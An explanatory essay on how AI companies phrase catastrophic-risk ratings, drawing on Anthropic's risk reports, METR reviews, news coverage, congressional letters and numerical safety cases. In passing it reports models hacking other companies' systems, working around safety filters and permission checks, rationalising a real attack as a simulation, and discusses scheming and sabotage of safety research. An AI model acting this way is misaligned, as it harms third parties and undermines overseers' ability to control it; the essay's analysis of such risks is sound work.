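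METR fully agreed with the report's claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks. It mostly agreed with the other two key claims, that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's main objection was that, although testers can read the working a model writes out before it answers, Opus 4 could in theory do "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without making it obvious in the tests. METR considered this unlikely, and the possibility only slightly reduced the evaluators' confidence in the rating.

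Several of METR's other objections were about vague wording. It wanted Anthropic to clarify what "complex tasks" meant, for example by stating how long a task would have to be before the model could no longer do it while covering its tracks. It also asked the company to identify which evidence would change the conclusion if that evidence turned out to be wrong.

METR's own labels had clearer definitions than Anthropic's ratings, though the definitions contained no numbers. A "minor" issue was very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion, a "significant" one created meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting that conclusion, and a "critical" one was likely to affect that conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the final review listed three significant issues, nine minor ones and no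 critical ones.

In February 2026, Anthropic again argued that the sabotage risk was "very low but not negligible", this time for Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one. METR also used its own evidence, including an estimate of how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete and preliminary results from several unreleased tests. Because the argument for a rating can change between versions even if the wording of the rating doesn't, a reader who cites an outside review in support of a rating should check which version the reviewers saw.

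The August rating for misalignment had a narrower review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the company's internal report. They started before Anthropic announced that it would give independent evaluators more access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions in response to its feedback.

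METR had less evidence for checking the rating that Anthropic had just raised than it had for its November review of the chapter on automated research, when it had a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. Reviewers who see only a report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence in it, but they can't easily tell whether the company left something out.

### Trusting the company's judgment

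The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised a similar concern about Anthropic's safety framework, which includes the risk reports. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the framework's main design principle is flexibility. Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so readers have to trust the company, and he saw little in the framework that seemed likely to bind it. The ratings have the same problem, because if "low" has no fixed limit, Anthropic could use the word for a higher risk next time without breaking any rule.

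Mowshowitz was more positive about the August report, even though it raised a risk rating. In thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, he admitted he had been wrong to be sceptical of periodic risk reports, because Anthropic had revealed a lot of new information that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those it described, but had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. He called the report "a moderately positive update overall", assuming the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". He was somewhat more reassured because he learned more from the disclosures than from the higher rating.

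Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment, and that AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. Outsiders can't cleanly test a rating of "low", for example, because it looks right if no catastrophe happens, and if one does, the company can reply that improbable events sometimes happen.

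Cotra also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. Companies report their models' results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. This problem affects numerical estimates as much as ratings.

### The case for ratings

The October 2025 report gives no precise figure, for good reason. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by one of its authors, explains why it was called a "risk report" and not a "safety case". In related fields, people often expect a safety case to use rigorous methods based on decades of statistics about how often things go wrong. AI safety has nothing comparable yet, and a figure such as 0.03% could make readers think that it does.

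A single figure can also depend on an arbitrary choice of method. Suppose one employee puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. Their ordinary average is about 1 in 200, while the geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for estimates this far apart, is about 1 in 3,200. Either figure would look precise without showing how much the two employees disagree. "Very low" doesn't show this either, and it might hide the disagreement as "serious possibility" did for Kent's colleagues, but it doesn't look precise.

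Ratings can also show that risk has changed when nobody can measure by how much. Anthropic's staff could judge that Mythos Preview posed more risk than earlier models without knowing whether the risk had doubled or tripled. The comparison was useful because it let the company warn readers in April that the risk was rising, four months before it changed the rating itself. Such comparisons only work over time if the company keeps rating the same event and using its words with the same meaning, or explains what it has changed.

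A company may still act when a rating is low. Cotra notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the recent incidents.

Ratings are most useful when the company also explains what would change them. In its October 2025 report, Anthropic said its rating depended on the model's limited capabilities, lack of consistent dangerous goals, and similarity to earlier models, and on the company's monitoring and security. It warned that the risk could increase substantially if any one of these reasons became substantially weaker.

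In February, Anthropic said that serious sabotage would be "very unlikely" if AI models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. It would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. Someone who learns that a company is giving its models more of this work and checking less of it can conclude, without waiting for the next rating, that the risk is rising.

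## What journalists and policymakers infer

Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages, so most people who hear about it will rely on a news story or an official's summary. A journalist or official summarizing a phrase like "low" or "cannot rule out" can easily misstate the event, its size, its probability or the company's confidence.

The best evidence on what readers infer would come from experiments in which people read a company's risk statement and then answer questions about it. The experiments on batteries, sea levels and medical conditions only suggest what such a test might find. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta write about safety in eight release documents, but it doesn't test how people interpret them.

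News stories and official letters are weaker evidence of what journalists and policymakers infer, because a reporter may understand a qualification and still cut it for space. But these texts do show what the next reader was told.

### From "cannot rule out" to "may have reached"

Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached some of its capability thresholds. A journalist might shorten this to "Argon may have reached its danger thresholds". Taken literally, both versions mean only that the chance is above zero.

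But the shorter version changes the information about confidence. "Cannot rule out" describes Google's evidence, and a reader who knows how companies use the phrase will also recognize a decision to take precautions. "May have reached" describes the model and is close to "possible", which a reader could take to mean about even odds. The shorter version also omits the word "some", which hides that Google ruled out other thresholds.

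Keeping the original phrase takes hardly any more space. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* conveys both OpenAI's uncertainty and its response in one sentence, which says that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

### The August rating, retold

In a system card on 1 September, Anthropic restated its August change of rating, saying it now assessed "the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low" because of increased uncertainty. The table compares that wording with accounts from three news outlets, the trade publication SC Media, and an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. These accounts include SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk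 assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), and the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*.

| Source | Account of the change | Main difference from Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations rose to "low" | Event: misalignment itself, not the catastrophic harm it might cause |
| The Next Web | Estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment rose to "low" | Probability: later calls the rating a "number" |
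| SiliconANGLE | Chance of "smaller hazards" rose to "low" | Size, event and probability |
| SC Media | Risk level for "smaller hazards" rose to "low" | Size |
| OECD | "Increased concerns" about misalignment and cybersecurity | Probability and size: gives neither the rating nor the scale of harm |

The most serious error is understating the size of a risk. SiliconANGLE put catastrophic harms, such as help with biological weapons, in "Threat Model 1", and "smaller hazards", such as a model tampering with an organization's systems, in "Threat Model 2". But in February, Anthropic had described the potential impact of such tampering as "in range of the very top risks we are concerned about". Anthropic's September system card describes the danger as misaligned actions that could substantially and irreversibly raise the odds of a global catastrophe. SiliconANGLE also mislabeled the categories.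 In that card, misalignment is the first of two "autonomy" threat models, automated research is the second, and weapons are numbered separately.

The mistake matters because a "low" chance of a catastrophe has a far higher expected harm than a "low" chance of a small hazard.

SC Media credited its account to SiliconANGLE and repeated both the phrase "smaller hazards" and the incorrect statement that Anthropic had disclosed its cybersecurity incidents in June. Anthropic disclosed them in July, and the review that uncovered them began only on 23 July. SC Media's article therefore shouldn't count as a second, independent reading of the report.

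A reporter could easily make this mistake. Anthropic's definition starts with a model interfering with one organization's systems, which sounds like an ordinary IT problem, and mentions the larger consequences only at the end. In August, the company also changed its description of those consequences from "catastrophic" to "significantly harmful". Most people understand why a biological weapon is dangerous, but a model that quietly spoils safety research leads to disaster only through several further steps. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, finds that policymakers are less aware of misalignment than of misuse, so many might not notice the error.

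SiliconANGLE also changed which event the probability described when it wrote that the models had a "very low" chance of causing these situations. Taken literally, that covers any tampering, however minor. Anthropic made no such claim, and in September it reported that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

Axios conveyed the size of the harm correctly when it told readers that the risk of "the most serious harms" was still low, but it then described the rating as the risk of misalignment. Anthropic already knew of some misalignment, and was rating the risk that it would lead to catastrophic harm. A reader who has just heard that Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems could reasonably find a "low" risk of misalignment absurd.

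All four news outlets reported the February rating as "very low", although the full rating for sabotage was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic also left out the last three words when it restated the change in September. Without them, the old rating sounds lower and the increase sounds larger.

Coverage also tended to leave out how confident Anthropic was in its rating. The Next Web was an exception. It quoted Anthropic's view that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and reported that senior people had argued both for and against raising the rating. The disagreement was described in a review of the report that Anthropic had asked its own model to write. A reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell that the company was divided. But The Next Web also wrote that Anthropic had "raised the number", which could lead readers to look for a probability that Anthropic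 never gave.

People who read all the reasoning can still disagree about which word fits. thezvi, who reviewed the whole report, pointed out that nobody has strict definitions of "very low", "low" and "medium", and was inclined to choose "medium".

An AI system generated the OECD entry, and the OECD warns readers not to report it as an official view. According to the entry, Anthropic will not release Model 2 because of concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. Anthropic, however, told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trained without intending to release them. The company could have had more than one reason, and thezvi thought danger was a plausible one. But the entry presents a guess about Anthropic's motive as something the company disclosed, so a reader would probably infer that Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to sell. The entry's title also mentions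 a raised cybersecurity risk, although cybersecurity wasn't one of the threats Anthropic rated.

News reports can also turn a low risk into no risk. SiliconANGLE wrote that Anthropic's faster AI research "is not believed to be a risk", and SC Media wrote that it posed no "perceived risk". Anthropic's September rating for automated research was "low", which leaves some risk. The difference matters because METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

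A short summary can still be accurate. In March, METR restated the sabotage rating in one sentence, describing the risk of catastrophic outcomes substantially caused by the model's misaligned actions as "very low but not negligible". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the April rating in full, including "very low, but higher than for previous models". Even so, its next sentence begins with "This increased risk", which shifts the discussion from the level of the risk to its direction.

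### What a member of Congress asked for

Officials can respond to an AI company's assurances without using its ratings. On 10 August, several members of Congress wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about three incidents in which the company's models had hacked other companies. Casar (2026), the congressman who led the letter, asked for logs and an account of what happened. Anthropic replied on 24 August, and Casar wrote again on 2 September, complaining that the reply was insufficient.

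In the second letter, which came 19 days after Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low", Casar asked how many times in the past year a model running inside the company had acted outside its permitted environment. He also asked which period, models and types of test Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. He didn't mention the rating or ask what probability it stood for.

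Casar asked good questions. The answers would specify the event, the period and the population, which are parts of a complete risk statement that "low" leaves out, and an outsider with the logs could check them. Some of the questions also bear directly on the rating, because Anthropic's August argument relied partly on its ability to detect and stop misaligned behaviour, and Casar noted that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. thezvi made the same objection to the report. But a count of past incidents can't show how likely a catastrophe is, so Casar would have needed to ask for that estimate separately.

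Casar used "rule out" differently from the AI companies. A company adds safeguards when it cannot rule out a capability, but Casar expected Anthropic to rule out the possibility that a model could correctly recognize a real attack and then convince itself it was in a simulation. Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 described this behavior. Casar also asked whether the company would commit to guardrails that "guarantee no recurrence".

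No amount of testing can provide such a guarantee. If each incident came from a single run, the observed rate was 3 in 141,006, or about 1 in 47,000. Suppose Anthropic improves its safeguards and then completes another 141,006 independent runs without an incident. The 95% upper bound on the rate would still be about 1 in 47,000. Even if incidents had become much rarer, Anthropic couldn't prove it from those runs alone. A more useful request would include a maximum rate and the number of runs that Anthropic must complete to support it.

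More confident wording doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic told Casar that the safeguards on its public products "would have prevented the behavior" in the three incidents. He replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without the logs.

Neither Casar's letters nor the International AI Safety Report, which was written to inform governments, treats "cannot rule out" as proof that a model has met a threshold. The report gives the phrase as a reason companies added safeguards. Two examples are too few to show how officials usually read the phrase.

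### "Low" and "more than 10%"

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, a week after the company repeated that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. In a post on X, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed. He put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", according to the post quoted in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

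The company's rating and Hubinger's figure describe different things.

| | Anthropic's rating | Hubinger's figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026 | AI in general, including future systems |
| Event | Catastrophic harm from misalignment | The death of all humans |
| Likelihood | "Low" | More than 10% |
| Period | No end date in the rating | The next decade |
| Whose judgment | The company's | His own |

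The difference between present and future models matters most. According to NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?*, Hubinger went on to write that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Someone can believe both that today's models are too limited to cause a catastrophe and that models five or ten years from now could kill everyone.

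Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 1 in 10,000 in the first year and doubles each year. The total over ten years is about 10%, and roughly half of it comes from the final year. A company could call the first year's risk low while one of its researchers is very worried about the decade, and the two views would be consistent.

In this example, the total for the first four years is only 0.15%, so the choice of period matters. Coxon and Hubinger used different periods. The end of the decade was about four years away, while "the next decade" runs until 2036. Axios combined their warnings into one about AI destroying humans "this decade". On the same day, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gave the period as the next decade but described the probability as a "non-zero chance". That phrase would also be true of a one-in-a-billion chance, so it reduced Hubinger's lower limit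 of 10% to something close to "we cannot rule it out".

Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* keeps the number and the time period. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* omits the time period from its headline and adds an ambiguous "could", which might mean a 10% chance that AI will be able to kill everyone. That is less alarming than a 10% chance that it will do so.

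In a PBS NewsHour interview on the website of TPT, a public television station in Minnesota, the presenter changed "more than 10%" to "roughly 10 percent". That turns a lower limit into a best guess, whereas Hubinger's words would also fit an estimate of 30%. But unlike the short headlines, the presenter made clear that the danger came from "a much more capable future A.I. system". Newport, a computer scientist and writer, changed the meaning most by presenting a forecast as a threat in his title.

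The figure then spread well beyond people who follow AI research. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, and describes the odds of disaster as a sudden "gut-level question" for lawmakers and investors. It also mentions odds of 10%, 20% and higher for an AI "catastrophe". "Catastrophe" could include events that kill far fewer people than extinction would, so figures for the two aren't directly comparable.

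### Why the two statements seem to conflict

A person who hears "low" in August and "more than 10%" in September, both from Anthropic, could easily conclude that the company was hiding something. Coxon encouraged this suspicion by writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. A reader who believes him may treat "low" as tact, as study participants did with "possibly" when they imagined a doctor telling them they would possibly go deaf.

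His charge is about what people tell the press, so it doesn't show that Anthropic softened its risk reports. METR has no obvious reason to be tactful on Anthropic's behalf, and it has repeatedly agreed that the risk from the company's existing models was low or very low. But that agreement doesn't show that the risk will stay low over the next decade.

News coverage can blur this distinction. The CBS News headline *Anthropic model gains access to third-party organization without permission, company says* is about something a current model did, but the page's description opens with Hubinger's 10% forecast. A viewer might think the 10% refers to the model in the headline.

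Anthropic's wording makes the confusion easier to understand. In February, Anthropic described its report as a risk assessment of its "activities as a whole", which include building more capable AI. It also concluded that its "continued AI development and deployment to date" passed a cost-benefit test. "To date" limits the claim to the past, but a reader could easily take "continued" to mean that the company had weighed the danger of what it would build next. According to thezvi, the August report is clear that it covers misalignment risks only from present models.

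Present and future risks aren't fully separate, though, because Anthropic's misalignment rating includes ways a current model could make a later catastrophe more likely, such as by sabotaging safety research. The size of the rated risk therefore depends partly on how likely that catastrophe already is, and the February report gave no estimate of that starting likelihood.

A reader who starts from Hubinger's 10% would calculate a thousand times as much expected harm from sabotage as one who starts from 0.01%, if both assume the same proportional increase. A policymaker who wants to know whether "low" is acceptable could therefore ask Anthropic which starting probability it used.

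## Putting numbers beside the words

A company that published the probabilities behind its words would have to choose where to put them. Official bodies usually put theirs in a separate table and expect readers to look phrases up, but an experiment suggests that few readers do.

### Brackets, links and pop-up notes

For *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia. Participants read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". After each one, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers had in mind.

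The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four formats. One group saw only the sentences. The other three also had access to the US intelligence scale, from a directive called ICD 203. Of these, one group saw the matching range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", another could open the full table through a link, and the last could see the range in a pop-up note by moving the mouse over the phrase.

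| Where the numbers were | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| Table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up note | 40% | 65% |
| Brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Overlap is the width of the range that two ranges share, divided by the total width they cover together. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the scale puts it at 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points out of 19, an overlap of 53%. The 66% for brackets is an average of such scores, not the percentage of readers who understood the phrase.

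The measure is harsh on narrow answers. Someone who reads "very unlikely" as 8–12% is well inside the official range but scores only 27%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, also thought it too harsh, but they got very similar results when they re-analysed the data with a different measure.

The links and pop-ups failed largely because people ignored them. Only 47% of the people with a link opened the table, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight sentences. Only 46% said they had used the pop-up notes, although the instructions had pointed them out. Even among people who used these features at least once, the average overlap was just 44% with the link and 49% with the pop-ups.

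Even when participants saw the official range in brackets, 18% of their best estimates fell outside it. Across the experiment, people agreed with the scale least on "unlikely", and their estimates varied much more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than for "likely" and "very likely". AI companies mainly write about harms they consider improbable, so they need words for improbable events most.

A company that defines its terms in an appendix should therefore expect most readers to miss the definitions. It could instead repeat the numerical range after each phrase, or put the number before the phrase, which may also keep readers from picturing extreme outcomes. The official scales are too coarse below 1%, so the company would need its own ranges. It would still have to state the size of the harm.

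### A safety case that adds up to 1 in 10,000

A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, can include numerical limits. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted a safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* for RobotCorp, an imaginary company that makes robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent to write some of the robots' software.

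The main claim in RobotCorp's safety case is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million, measured over the lifetime of the products built with the agent. The claim specifies the event, its size, its probability and a period, whereas none of the twelve company frameworks that SaferAI scored in 2025 combined severity with probability. Google DeepMind's safety case, which RobotCorp's used as a starting point, left "severe harm" undefined. Reviewers took it to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit.

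The draft then divides the 1 in 10,000 among different causes. Harm that involves human malice gets 1 in 20,000, and harm without malice gets the other 1 in 20,000. The limit for harm without malice splits again, into 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, which means that the agent secretly pursues a goal the company didn't intend. Adding the limits back up gives the original figure:

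Without malice: 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 2/40,000 = 1/20,000

All harm: 1/20,000 + 1/20,000 = 2/20,000 = 1/10,000

Barrett and colleagues justify the addition with a rule that every harmful scenario belongs to exactly one branch. A scenario with several causes goes to the branch for the main one. Counting a scenario twice would do no damage, because the sum would then exceed the true total, but leaving one out could make the sum too low. For example, if a malicious employee exploits a mistake by the agent, the team studying malice and the team studying mistakes might each leave the case to the other. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the rule on such mixed cases.

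These figures are limits that the company has to meet, not estimates of the risk. The split doesn't have to be equal, since 1 in 12,000 for one branch and 1 in 60,000 for the other would also add up to 1 in 10,000. The paper lists as an open weakness that the 1 in 10,000 isn't derived from anything. Much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and the draft supports only a decision to fund more work, not one to start using the agent.

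Stating numbers does make gaps easier to find. One level further down, the draft splits scheming into harm through the robots' code and harm through the agent's direct actions on the company's systems. The limit for both together is 1 in 40,000, but the draft gives all of that to the robots' code alone, which leaves nothing for the direct actions. Readers couldn't have noticed this mismatch if the draft had called both risks "very low". The paper says that it has not yet set the limits at this level, so this part is unfinished.

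RobotCorp could not confirm such a limit just by waiting to see whether harm occurred. By the zero-failure formula, it would need about 120,000 three-month periods without harm, or 30,000 years, to show with 95% confidence that the chance per period is below 1 in 40,000. It would instead have to combine evidence about separate steps. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 50 chance of writing dangerous code, reviewers then have a 1 in 40 chance of missing it, and the robot's physical limits then have a 1 in 20 chance of failing to prevent the harm. Multiplying these invented figures gives 1 in 40,000. The result is valid only if each chance is estimated assuming the earlier failures have happened, because code subtle enough to fool a reviewer may also be unusually dangerous.

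### Confidence in the argument

A safety case can state a precise limit and still contain a bad argument. In an earlier paper, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) explored how to express confidence in the argument as a separate probability. They compared it to a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sun are wrong one time in 20, a listener can have 95% confidence in the next one.

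This second probability can matter more than the first. Suppose a company argues that the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000, and there is a 5% chance that its argument is wrong. If the chance of disaster would then be 1 in 100, the overall chance is

0.95 × 1/10,000 + 0.05 × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,700

which is six times the stated figure. Most of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

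To estimate confidence in a conclusion, an assessor starts by giving each of the most basic claims a probability based on the evidence for it, and does the same for the assumptions that hold the argument together. If the conclusion requires all of these to be true, and they are independent, the assessor can multiply their probabilities.

The 2025 paper applies this to a claim that a company would detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. The company has one day to detect the attack, five to update its safety case and one to shut the system down. The paper gives these steps illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, which multiply to 43%. Four further assumptions reduce this to about 20%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead. The three steps contribute 40, 10 and 20 points of doubt, and the assumptions take the total above 100, so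 confidence falls to zero.

To reach 95% confidence in this small argument, each of its seven parts would need a probability p such that

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be so sure about questions such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system. A full safety case is also much longer, and with 70 parts, each would need about 99.93% confidence.

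The calculation also gives a lower score to a developer that states an assumption openly than to one that makes the same assumption without mentioning it. A developer can raise its score by finding separate arguments for the same claim. If two independent arguments are each 90% likely to be sound, there is only a 1% chance that both fail. But real arguments are often not independent, because they share weaknesses such as reliance on the same overworked team.

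Safety specialists are mostly sceptical of putting numbers on confidence. In a study that the 2025 paper cites, 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed had negative views of the practice and only one was positive. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the underlying method, think the absolute figures mean little and recommend them only for comparing arguments or finding weak points.

Someone also has to supply the starting probabilities. Barrett and colleagues experimented with a panel of 50 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, which played roles such as economist and policy analyst. Each copy produced an estimate, received a summary of the panel's answers and produced a new estimate, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities matched how often events happened more closely than forecasts from the site Metaculus. The panel assigned a 67% probability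 to the objection that developers have incentives not to shut a system down. Repeated runs differed by only a few points, but copies of one model can agree because they all make the same mistake.

### Objections to publishing numbers

Many of the harms that AI companies worry about have never happened, so nobody can count how often they occur. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives loss of control over AI as an example of a risk without relevant historical data. Analysts can use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting expert judgments, but according to the review, the method's limits for advanced AI have not been studied enough.

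A wide range can express this ignorance honestly. A company that puts the chance of a disaster between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 admits that it is unsure by a factor of 100, but still tells readers that it rejects 1 in 10. It can also say how confident it is and why, for example because the experts it asked disagreed.

A range doesn't help with a harm that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between catastrophes that have happened, ones people have only imagined and ones nobody has yet imagined. Doctors testing a new drug already know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. With AI, the list of possible harms is incomplete, and analysts may wrongly assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

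The paper's solution is to keep extending the list. One group writes detailed scenarios, a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each, and they then repeat the process. The US government's terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

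A safety case needs an upper limit on the total risk, but adding up the listed scenarios gives only a lower limit, because any harm missing from the list would add to it. In principle, RobotCorp's two main branches cover even unimagined harms, since every harm either involves malice or doesn't, but somebody still has to guess how much risk the unimagined ones contribute. A company could state that guess, for example by writing that it had doubled its estimate to allow for harms it had not thought of. A reader who considers doubling too little could then use a larger factor.

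Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when they are used to compare different kinds of risk. They also warn that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and so may create a false sense of safety. Rounding reduces false precision a little, because "about 1 in 3,000" looks less like a measurement than "0.033%".

People may also get used to numbers that stand for judgment. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit where, between 2004 and 2011, an official promoted adding scores out of ten after uncertainty phrases, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts resisted at first, partly because they feared that readers would mistake the scores for scientific calculations. They later got used to the practice, and the scores drew more attention to the judgments in their reports. This account comes from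 the official who promoted the scores, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment.

Legal and competitive risks can deter a company from publishing numbers. If it published a 1 in 1,000 chance of a deadly attack and an attack then happened, the figure could be used in court as evidence that it had foreseen the danger. The company might also look more reckless than a competitor that wrote "low" about the same risk. A rule requiring all companies to publish numbers would remove most of that competitive disadvantage, but the EU's code of practice doesn't require them. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it accepts a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros, but also a one-word score such as "moderate", or a pair such as probability "unlikely" and impact "high". Even the pair is an improvement on "low risk", because it separates the size of the harm from its probability.

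Most of these objections apply to words as well. A company that releases a model because the risk is "low" has compared that risk with something, such as the model's benefits or the risk from other models. To make that comparison, it needs at least a rough idea of whether the chance of disaster is closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and readers can't learn that from the word "low". Leaving out the number protects readers from false precision, but it also prevents them from checking the company's judgment.

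### Who should set the limits

Even an honest estimate doesn't show how much risk is acceptable. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should decide this. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford, surveyed 166 people from universities, governments, companies and civil society in autumn 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), but not everyone answered every question.

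| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels of companies, governments, academics, affected people and others | +1.08 |

Participants supported capability thresholds (1.13), risk thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm (1.07), and "red lines", which are capabilities that no safeguard would make acceptable (1.01). They also wanted separate risk thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22). They were nearly neutral about thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model (0.28).

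Participants gave lukewarm support to the statement that thresholds should be numerical values or ranges. It scored 0.62, and 32% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any statement. Participants agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a model (1.22), but were exactly neutral on average about a strict rule blocking any model above the threshold. The researchers attribute this mainly to unreliable methods for estimating risk.

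Participants were more worried about who would do the estimating. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay below them (1.44). A numerical limit could increase the temptation to downplay risks, because a company just above the limit would need only a slightly lower estimate to pass. Of all the statements in the survey, participants agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

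Participants from the private sector were less keen on some forms of oversight. They agreed only mildly (0.50) that a company should notify an independent public body if a model passed a capability threshold, while other participants agreed more strongly (1.33). The survey is limited as evidence because many participants came from the OECD's own network of experts, and the researchers admit that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. It also predates nearly all the company statements that use "cannot rule out".

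### A "cannot rule out" sentence with every part filled in

Several companies have published a version of this sentence: "We cannot rule out that the model could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons." A complete version, with invented figures, might read as follows.

> We estimate that 1% of people with basic biology training could make a known biological weapon using only the internet. We estimate a 20–40% chance that this model, without safeguards, would raise that share to at least 5%. If the model has this ability, we estimate a chance of 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200 that, despite our safeguards, someone in the world will use it during 2027 to kill more than 1,000 people in an attack they could not otherwise have carried out. If it does not, we count that chance as zero. The overall chance is therefore between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500. We would expect such an attack to kill about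 5,000 people. We have low confidence in these estimates because they are based on one trial with 40 participants and the judgment of 12 outside experts. We use our strongest safeguards whenever the chance that a model has this ability is above 2%.

A reader can now calculate the expected harm, between 0.5 and 10 deaths during the year. They can also see that the chance the model has the ability is at least ten times the company's cut-off for using its strongest safeguards.

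The new version is much longer, and a company may not be able to defend all of it. If its estimate of the chance of an attack is too speculative, the company can leave it out, along with the overall chance that depends on it. It can still define "meaningfully", give the 20–40% chance that the model has the ability, and state the 2% cut-off for using its strongest safeguards.
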